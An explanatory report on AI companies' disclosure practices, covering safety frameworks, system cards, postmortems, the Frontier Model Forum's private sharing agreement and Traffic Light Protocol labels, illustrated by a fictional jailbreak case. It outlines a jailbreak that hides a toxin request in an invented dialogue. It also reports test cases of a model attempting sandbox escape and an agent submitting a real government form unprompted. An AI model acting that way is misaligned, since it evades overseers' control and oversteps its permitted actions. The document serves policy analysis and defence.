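# Publishing AI Safety Policies, Test Results and Incident Reports, or Sharing Threat Information Privately

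## What kinds of information are at stake, and who could receive them?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, set policies on which dangerous abilities to test for, run the tests, investigate what goes wrong and watch for people who misuse their models. They publish some of what they learn, share some with other companies under confidentiality agreements, and give some only to government agencies or outside evaluators. People disagree about how much should go to each audience, partly because a description of a weakness helps both people who want to fix it and people who want to exploit it.

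Staff at Larkfield, a fictional developer, notice that a customer has got the company's model to give instructions for making a toxin. The customer hid the request inside a long invented dialogue, and the filters did not catch it. An input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block is called a *jailbreak*. Larkfield's engineers try the same text on three competitors' models, and it works on two.

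The two competitors need the exact text of the jailbreak soon, because they cannot easily build a filter against something they have not seen. They would also want to know how serious the jailbreak is. Developers have lacked a common scale for this, but the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that large AI developers fund and that runs their information-sharing agreement, has now proposed one. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easily someone can deploy them. A government agency would care less about the wording than about who the customer was, what the model gave them and whether it could lead to a working weapon. An outside evaluator, an organisation that tests models independently of the developer, could try the text on the repaired model to check that the repair holds. Businesses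 that have built products on Larkfield's model need to know whether the same thing happened through their products. The public could learn that the jailbreak existed, how long it worked and what Larkfield changed, with or without the text itself.

The public is the widest of these audiences. It includes journalists, customers and attackers, and a company cannot take back what it has told them. Other developers can use technical detail quickly, but they are also competitors, so competition law applies to any exchange between them. Government is two audiences. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend networks, and its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) invites AI companies to share security information voluntarily. Other parts of the same government enforce rules and may punish the sender. Outside evaluators can see material that the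 public does not. Affected parties are the people and organisations whose systems, data or customers an event has affected, including some who have never dealt with the developer. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance published in October by the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, has a separate practice for each of affected parties, government and the public.

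### Four kinds of material

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. Companies have their own names for it, such as "preparedness framework" or "scaling policy". Typically the company lists areas of concern, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, sets a capability level for each that would call for stronger safeguards, and commits to applying them. The framework does not usually include who is on call for emergencies.

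An *internal playbook* contains the working procedures behind a safety framework, such as escalation steps, detection rules and shutdown criteria. Google described part of one in its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026. Its crisis process makes one role responsible for centralizing all critical information about an incident, managing the communication channels and the live document that serves as the agreed record, and notifying executives. NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to go further and write down how they intend to respond to defined scenarios, set criteria for scoring severity, and run drills.

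*Evaluation results* record what a model did in tests. Companies publish many of them in a *system card*, a report released with a model that describes its safety test results and safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* relays a typical entry from Anthropic's card for its Opus 5.5 model, which says that the model tried to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment in which the test took place, in 1.5 percent of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete its task any other way, so the percentage describes its behavior only under that condition. To check the figure, a reader would need at least the instructions the model received, the log of its actions and the testers' rule for what counted as an attempt.

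A *postmortem* is a written account of an incident covering what happened, why, and what the company changed. A candid one may set out exactly what failed, when the company discovered it, what engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short, as Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out. Good evidence has to exist first, and he notes that the October guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and to reconstruct what their AI agents did. (An agent is an AI system that can act by itself, for example by running programs or filling in web forms.)

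Which events deserve a postmortem depends on what counts as an incident, and definitions vary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that "did or could have caused harm". Other writers put events that could foreseeably have caused an incident but didn't in a separate category, *near misses*. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation, proposed sorting incidents by the AI's role, separating attacks on the AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. Larkfield's case is hard to classify under this scheme because their examples of attacks include adversarial inputs, while their examples of misuse include help with making a bioweapon.

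NIST, NSA and CISA added a narrower term in October. A *control incident* is an event in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits. (The agencies write "SI control incident" because an executive order told them to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) Hoefer gives an example from Anthropic's tests, in which a model told to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a live State Department website and submitted it there without being told to. Larkfield's jailbreak would not qualify, since a person set out to make the model misbehave.

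The last kind is *threat intelligence*, information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which defenders use to detect or block them. Larkfield's file on its customer might hold the jailbreak text, the network addresses the customer connected from, payment details, and a guess at who was behind the account. A company can limit what it tells the public to the attackers' tactics. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists OpenAI reports from February 2024 to June 2025 that describe phishing, malware development and influence campaigns by people using the company's models.

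### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "sharing" and "reporting" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum tried to distinguish the terms in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief that compares three activities by timing, direction, purpose and actors.

The Forum uses *information sharing* to mean an ongoing exchange of findings and threat intelligence among industry, researchers and government. They share to learn from one another and prevent future harm, without waiting for a particular event to require it. This depends on trust, because participants hold back if they fear that a disclosure will lead to a penalty or lawsuit, or give a rival an advantage. Larkfield's message to its two competitors would be information sharing. *Members-only sharing* is the exchange of information under an agreement that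 limits who sees it and how they may use it, as the FMF's members do.

*Incident reporting* means notifying a designated authority of an event that meets defined criteria, within a set period after it happens. The information typically flows one way, from industry to regulators or oversight bodies, so that they are aware of incidents and can exercise oversight. A law, regulation or order usually creates the duty, although a company can also report voluntarily. Larkfield would have to work out whether its jailbreak met the criteria.

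*Incident response* is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering. It happens in real time, mostly inside the affected company, though outside lawyers, forensic consultants or government agencies join in serious cases. Who shares information with whom depends on the circumstances. Larkfield is doing incident response when it suspends the account and rebuilds its filter. The Forum argues that a company with a tested playbook will do this better than one that improvises.

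These distinctions are useful, but the Frontier Model Forum has an interest in how they are drawn, because the large developers that fund it are among the companies that would have to file reports. The Forum said at the NIST workshop that it takes no part in mandatory reporting itself. It wants a narrow definition of a reportable incident, with near misses shared through voluntary channels. It argues that too many minor reports could make serious ones harder to notice, and that companies will share less with each other if sharing triggers a duty to report. Both reasons are plausible, but this approach would let the company that had the near miss decide whether to tell a regulator. Wei and Heim define incidents more broadly, including events that could have caused harm but didn't. They also include reports from users, victims and others who know about an incident, as well as from companies.

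The Frontier Model Forum's comparison doesn't include publication, though a company can publish alongside any of the three activities. Like reporting, publication sends information one way, but it makes the information available to everyone at once, and the company chooses when to publish unless a law sets the timing. The company also has less control over how published information is used. Recipients under the Forum's agreement may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, a condition that can't bind everyone who reads a web page. This matters for material that carries an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from spreading true information. The Forum's *Progress Update* on its agreement includes plans to share some tools and resources that the Forum considers too sensitive for public release because of this risk.

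### How far a recipient may pass something on

There are many steps between a closed meeting and a web page, and computer security teams have a set of labels for them. The current version is FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*; FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, released it in August 2022. The sender marks a document, message or conversation with one of four labels:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people present.
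- TLP:AMBER lets recipients pass the information on within their organisation and to its clients, where those people need to know it. A stricter form, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN lets it circulate within a wider community, but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The October 2026 guidance carries this label.

Anyone who wants to go beyond the label must ask the sender.

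Suppose Larkfield marks the jailbreak text AMBER+STRICT. Engineers at the two competitors can use it to rebuild their filters but cannot forward it to business customers. They can still use it to protect those customers, because CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) permits recipients to use such information on behalf of outside organisations as long as they do not share it with them. Plain AMBER would also allow sharing with clients, but the protocol defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, and a business that only rents an AI model may not qualify. Under GREEN, the text could spread further than an AI company intends. If the sender does not specify a community, recipients should assume the whole cybersecurity community, which is far larger than a handful of AI developers.

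The rules also cover information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which firms in one sector exchange security information. If a company sends AMBER material to an ISAC, CISA allows the center's managers to distribute it to members, but members may not forward it to one another. The managers need the company's permission to distribute AMBER+STRICT material.

The labels rely on good faith because they are not legally binding, according to CISA. FIRST also does not intend them to affect freedom-of-information law, so an AMBER label on a file that Larkfield sends to a government agency would not, by itself, block a public records request. The labels also do not restrict what a recipient does with the information internally. A group that wants such limits has to write them into a separate agreement.

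### Defence and accountability

Arguments about openness often mix two aims, defence and accountability. Defence means stopping a particular threat quickly. It requires giving technical detail to people who can act on it, and it succeeds when the attack no longer works. Accountability means that outsiders can judge whether a company acts safely. It can often wait some weeks, but it requires a full account, including unflattering parts, and a reader who does not depend on the company.

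Suppose Larkfield's competitors fix the vulnerability within two days. The defence has worked, but suppose one of Larkfield's own testers had warned of the same trick a month earlier and a manager had delayed the repair. The competitors don't need to know about the delay to fix their models, so the exchange between the companies may never reveal it. A public postmortem could disclose the warning and the delay but leave out the jailbreak text, which would serve accountability while giving other developers little to build a filter from. A company therefore doesn't meet a demand for scrutiny by pointing to what it shares with rivals, and a critic doesn't need the text of a working attack to hold the company accountable.

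The two aims draw on some of the same material. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists as one benefit that a developer can revise its safety framework or emergency plans in light of what others report about new risks. To do that, the developer needs to know why safeguards failed elsewhere, which anyone judging the other company's conduct would also want to know. Hoefer points out that a candid report that helps engineers prevent the next incident may also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. A company that expects a prosecutor to read its report therefore has a reason to share less information with engineers.

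It need not send everyone the same document, however. For each kind of material, these are versions that a company could give to each audience:

| Material | Public | Other developers | Government | Outside evaluators | Affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | Full text | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Internal playbook | Outline | Selected detection rules | Emergency contacts, shutdown criteria | Full text, with records of drills | Whom to contact, what notice to expect |
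| Evaluation results | System card | Test methods, dangerous capabilities found | Detailed findings on security risks | Raw results, access to the model | Results for the product they use |
| Postmortem | Edited account | Technical cause and repair | Full account with dates | Logs and other evidence | What happened to their systems or data |
| Threat intelligence | Description of tactics | Jailbreak text, traces of the attacker | Suspected identity of the attacker | Jailbreak text, to test the repair | Warning, and traces to look for |

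## What do AI companies publish, and what does publication achieve?

Much of what the public knows about AI companies' safety work comes from the companies' own documents. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised to publish a framework but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither.

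### One company's documents

Anthropic makes a useful example because Stelling and colleagues gave an earlier version of its framework the highest score of the twelve, so gaps in its documents are probably at least as wide elsewhere. The company calls the framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company names four developments that would call for stronger safeguards:

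- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to design new ones.
- People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that sabotage by those systems could raise the odds of a later catastrophe.
- AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, above all in AI itself.

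For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks every developer should do. Larkfield's jailbreak would fall under the first heading. There Anthropic promises filters at least as strong as its original Constitutional Classifiers (AI models that screen requests and answers). It also promises access controls, attack exercises, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and the use of threat intelligence. Readers can't tell from this how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it, who reads the alert, or how soon someone has to suspend the account. Those rules belong to the internal playbook.

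An older text comes closer to the playbook. Anthropic (2026) has kept an October 2024 entry in its online log of changes to the policy, describing the safeguards it was then planning. The plan had four layers: limits on who gets which kind of access, real-time filters, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. A small, cheap model might scan everything and pass suspicious material to a stronger one. Hard cases would go to human reviewers under escalation protocols, which Anthropic did not describe. The security plans included fake model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as bait for intruders. Anthropic said it had kept the security overview general to avoid weakening its defences.

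Since February 2026 the company has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers all the models that Anthropic has released, and some that it hasn't. The company must explain in it whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. The August *Risk Report* (2026) presents Anthropic's case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Critics can therefore dispute one claim while accepting the others. The report also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, for instance that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

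The public gets an edited version of these reports. Under the policy, Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy. It promises to disclose that it made each cut and to try to give a brief reason, but warns that the reason will often be very general.

System cards are narrower. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research. Anthropic said in the system card, and repeated in its change log, that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Readers of the card therefore learn Anthropic's conclusion and how confident the company is in it, but they can't repeat an assessment that rests partly on staff judgement. Anthropic also published what it called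 the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which suggests that the company kept a fuller version private.

### How outsiders score the record

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI marked the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI got 33 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. The researchers had deliberately chosen an ambitious standard, and even a framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have reached only 54 percent.

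Two of the criteria bear directly on the choice between publishing information and sharing it privately. For one, the researchers looked for a commitment to tell the public about risks. For the other, they looked for a commitment to share information with other companies and with government. These are the results for five of the companies:

| Company | Whole framework | Telling the public about risks | Sharing with peers and government |
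|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 75% |

A company can evidently make firm promises to one audience and vague ones to another. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its basic protections, and to share findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, had promised to share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with its government. OpenAI mentioned working with government and industry bodies but didn't specify what it would share. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less on this criterion, often because they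 wrote "may" or "aim to".

A company with a low score may still share information. OpenAI, for example, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and may well share more than its framework promises. A company may also share less than its score suggests, because the researchers scored written commitments and could not see whether companies kept them. They point out that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document similar to a system card.

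*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had made 100 items public, ranging from the sources of their training data to outside risk evaluations and incidents of misuse. Two team members scored each item separately and then settled their disagreements. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power behind their models, and how people use the models after release.

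The average in 2024 was 58, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse. Part of the fall is probably due to changes in the scoring. They wrote 55 of the 100 items from scratch, left only 9 unchanged and made several stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". But some companies did also disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

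### The case for publishing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that companies should publish more. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars for advice on governing AI in September 2024, and the report came out the following June. Its approach is "trust but verify". Developers know more about their systems than anyone else does, so lawmakers should draw on that knowledge, but lawmakers also need a way to check what developers tell them. The report predicts that greater transparency will improve accountability, competition and public trust. It cites consumer products and energy as fields where policy worked better when it combined industry expertise with independent checks.

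Bommasani and his colleagues do not think publication is enough. They also want protection for whistleblowers, a safe harbour for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after release, partly because these can reveal information a company would not volunteer. Bommasani and several of those colleagues also worked on the transparency index, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent evidence of how opaque the industry is.

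Publication could do good in several ways, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Checking the methods

Outsiders can find mistakes that a company missed. For example, in February 2026, Anthropic defined one of its thresholds using the phrase "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic's log, readers told the company that some of its language needed clarifying. The phrase could mean that AI was improving at twice the old rate, or that researchers had become twice as productive, which need not double the speed of progress.

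Anthropic rewrote the definition on 2 April and chose the first meaning. Version 3.4 includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Making two years of such progress in a single year would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Readers can now judge much better what would meet the definition.

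Checking test results is harder. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose many evaluations but often say little about how they ran them. They counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the company had released the code and the prompts, and many had not. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, although a model that has already seen the questions can do well without having the ability being tested. A company may have good reasons to withhold the prompts for a test about bioweapons, but outsiders then have to take the result on trust, as they do with Anthropic's figure for escape attempts by Opus 5.5.

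Even so, an incomplete report can give experts material to critique. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 blog post by thezvi, reports that the evaluation organisation METR questioned the methods of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. It is hard to know how much publication contributed to METR's critique, because Anthropic's policy allows the company to show outside reviewers more than it shows the public.

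An obvious objection is that companies will publish whatever flatters them, or text too general to use, and the evidence for this is strong. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. The frameworks often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching conditions to them, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. The transparency index shows a similar preference for easy disclosures. Nine of the 13 companies named the provider of their computing power, the only item about the resources behind their models that a large majority disclosed.

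This is a good argument against counting documents but a weaker one against publication, because even vague text lets an assessor identify what is missing. Wan and colleagues responded by asking for details, such as which abilities a company had specifically trained its model to have.

Another worry is that a company will avoid running a test if it has to publish the result. If Larkfield's managers suspected that their model could help someone make a toxin, a rule that covered only completed tests would give them a reason not to find out. One remedy is to fix the tests in advance. Naver, a South Korean company, committed to evaluating its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 10 percent or less on how often the company would test, so most of these developers have left themselves room to delay, though the scores don't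 show that any did so to avoid publishing. The worry is reasonable but rests on incentives, because neither scoring study could have detected a skipped test, which leaves no document to score.

### Holding a company to its word

Anyone can compare a published promise with a later version of it. Stelling and colleagues did this for two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. By August it wrote only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had described one threshold as AI substantially speeding up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It changed this to substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which is much harder to check. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so the researchers could not tell whether the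 companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

Anthropic's rewriting of its policy in February 2026 is a better test of what publication can do, because the promise involved was more important and the company explained itself. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

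When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version added the Risk Reports but dropped the promise to hold back regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument depends on whether a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping, and outsiders have little evidence to settle that. But Stelling and colleagues note that if every company measures itself against its rivals, one company's lower standard lowers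 the baseline for the rest.

Some promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions are met and will have to use its judgement. An outsider will usually know even less, so this promise is harder to check than the old one.

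Anthropic's old promise was never as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

Publication made the change visible by letting outsiders compare the two versions. Stelling and colleagues, who recorded the loss of the pause commitment, contrasted Anthropic's long public explanation with the unexplained changes elsewhere. Criticism of the change also lasted. In October, thezvi reported that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, had included the abandoned commitment in a list of complaints, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied to him at length.

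Publicity did not prevent or reverse the change. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times without restoring the promise. Under Anthropic's rules, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company need not publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so readers can object to a change but have no right to comment beforehand. California can now fine large developers that violate their own frameworks, but it isn't obvious how fines would help when a company rewrites its framework first.

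Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November that the company had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, said the essay announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is a different step. On either account, a company can hold back without having promised to. But a published promise lets outsiders ask whether the company has met its condition for going ahead, when they would otherwise mostly have to accept its word about when to stop and resume.

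When a company publishes its promises, it also gives its critics material, and some people argue that this penalises companies for being open. Anthropic's record gives that argument some support. In 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its first policy, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In the same update, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. Readers could see the change as correcting a bad rule or as loosening a rule the company had broken, but they could debate this only because Anthropic had disclosed its lapses.

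Calvin's list also included Anthropic's own announcement that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development work. But criticism is a mild punishment, and Anthropic's openness helped it earn the top score for frameworks. Neither scoring study measured whether candid companies lose customers or attract more lawsuits, so there is little evidence that candor brings these heavier penalties.

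Scoring methods can increase or reduce the advantage a company gains by not disclosing information. Stelling and colleagues assessed only companies that had published a framework, so Mistral AI avoided a bad mark by not publishing one. Wan and colleagues used public information to score Mistral AI and five other companies that had not submitted a report, and Mistral AI finished in the bottom group. Assessors remove some of the advantage of silence when they count it as a failure to disclose.

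### Learning from other developers

The Frontier Model Forum has only a few members, while a published document can also reach a start-up, a university laboratory or a developer in a country with no such group. A small company could copy Anthropic's plan to screen material with a cheap model before using a stronger one, without learning which requests would set off the filters. It could also borrow Meta's published scenarios, which describe concrete ways someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe.

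Leading developers could learn from other companies too. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the company that did best was outside the five they considered most advanced. Nvidia, for example, committed to regular safety drills to test its emergency plans.

Companies do not necessarily follow good examples, even when they are available. On governance, a framework that combined the best existing answers would have scored 75 percent, but the median score was 20 percent. Most of these governance practices need no new science. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. The researchers suggest that companies have not adopted governance practices that already exist, whereas the methods for analysing risk may not exist yet. Publication can help spread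 existing practices only if something else, such as pressure from customers or regulators, gives companies a reason to copy what they read.

Companies sometimes say they publish less because direct competitors can learn from the same documents as small developers. This concern makes most sense for training data and computing power, which matter commercially and which companies disclose least. Copyright lawsuits may also explain why companies keep quiet about their data. The concern is much weaker for safety frameworks, because a rival gains little from knowing how often Larkfield tests its models or who can overrule its chief executive. Detailed evaluation methods fall in between, because a technique for drawing out a dangerous ability may also reveal how to build a more capable model. Neither study measured whether a competitor had benefited from a safety disclosure.

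### Comparing companies

Buyers, insurers and lawmakers often need to know which of several companies is more careful. Lawmakers have clearly used what companies published. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 first edition of their index informed the EU's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. Voluntary publication showed legislators what at least some companies could already do.

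The evidence that buyers push companies to be more transparent is only suggestive. The three companies at the top of the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as focused on businesses, scored in the middle, and one company refused to take part, saying that this kind of transparency did not suit firms that sell to businesses. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index finished in the middle group. The researchers suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very good one.

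Assessors also disagree, which would make an insurer's job harder. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. They report that AI Lab Watch, which counted a wider range of evidence, such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5 percent. Both results may be fair answers to different questions. An insurer pricing the risk of an accident would want to know what safeguards a company actually runs, and it can't learn that from a framework or a ranking of frameworks.

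Comparing companies can also lead them to publish more. For the 2024 index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on almost 17 of the 100 items on average. In 2025, discussions with the researchers about draft scores led companies to clarify or correct their disclosures, and scores rose by nearly 10 points on average. This works only while companies cooperate, and the number submitting reports fell from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies for the 2025 index, but ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part and received no score.

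## How do AI companies share threat information privately?

The large AI developers have one standing arrangement for sharing threat information privately with each other, an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Before that, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped to alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. That approach works for material a company is willing to publish, but sharing more sensitive material required limits on who could see it and what they could do with it. The companies' lawyers and technical experts spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the Forum.

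### What the agreement allows

All the Forum's members signed. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee in June that there were six, all of them party to the agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that attackers could exploit in a model. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to make a model misbehave.
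- *Threats* are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A company might share who the attackers seem to be, how they got in and what technical traces they left.
- *Capabilities of concern* are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

Companies in many industries share the first two kinds of information about their computer systems. Sharing the third is more unusual, because a company tells its rivals what its product can do. If Larkfield told competitors that its next model could guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, they would know to look for the same ability in their own models, but they would also learn something about Larkfield's unreleased model.

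Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2026:

- detecting threats, for example by building profiles of attackers
- developing models more safely, for example by creating training examples that close a known gap
- preparing plans for incident response
- evaluating models
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks
- doing safety research
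- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring for misuse, unauthorised access and odd behavior
- finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems

The categories overlap, and Larkfield's jailbreak could be useful in most of them. A competitor could train its model to refuse requests hidden in long dialogues, add the text to its tests, and search old logs for other customers who tried the same jailbreak.

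For most of these purposes, the Forum requires that the information be used only for safety or security. This matters when the information has another use. For example, a rival might also learn from Larkfield's jailbreak how Larkfield's model handles long conversations, and could use that to improve its own product. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure that the companies comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained how. Engineers can't forget what they have read, so the condition probably depends a good deal on trust.

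### One jailbreak, from finder to recipient

Suppose Larkfield and both its competitors belong to the Forum. The Forum has described its procedures only in general terms, so parts of the jailbreak's route are inferred.

The Forum has confirmed that the agreement covers jailbreaks and is meant for major risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a toxin should qualify, unlike one that makes a model swear. Presumably someone at Larkfield checks whether a jailbreak qualifies before the company shares anything, perhaps a lawyer and the engineer who found it. They would probably also remove the customer's payment details and anything about Larkfield's business that the recipients do not need. They could decide to send nothing, because the agreement is voluntary.

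Members that share threat information can do so through what the Frontier Model Forum calls secure, confidential exchange. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's February 2026 progress update, mentions "jailbreak repositories" among the things members have shared. This suggests that members can consult collections of jailbreaks, perhaps alongside individual alerts. The Forum hasn't said whether its staff check reports before passing them on, whether every member receives them, or how soon.

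The Frontier Model Forum says it brings together the teams that build technical solutions to these risks, so the text should reach people who can use it. They would presumably try it on their own models, change their filters and then test variations of it, though this is again inference. The Forum has not described any duty to tell Larkfield what happened. Hearing back would be useful, because the jailbreak failed on one of the three models Larkfield tried, and its engineers would like to know which safeguard stopped it.

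The Forum also has not said whether recipients learn which company sent a report. A company might admit a weakness more readily if its name were withheld. The Forum could remove the sender's name and pass on the rest, which would be fast. But with only six members, a rival might guess the sender from the timing or from the style of the model's answers. The Forum could also wait until several members had reported similar jailbreaks and then describe the pattern. That would hide the senders better, but it would leave a working jailbreak in use for longer.

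Under either approach, recipients would have to send their questions through the Forum and would find it harder to judge a report's reliability. Anonymity would also protect a company that kept making the same mistake. Quicker repairs may justify these drawbacks, but the channel would become even less useful for holding anyone to account.

### What the companies have achieved

In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop material on biology and hacking prompts that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The material included guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them.

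In May, the Frontier Model Forum made a stronger claim, that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. Outsiders don't know how many reports the companies exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how long a report took to reach someone who could act on it. They also don't know how many flaws the recipients fixed, or whether the recipients would soon have found the same flaws themselves. The claims are plausible, since a company that receives a working jailbreak has good reason to block it. But they come from the organisation that runs the scheme, which the participating companies fund.

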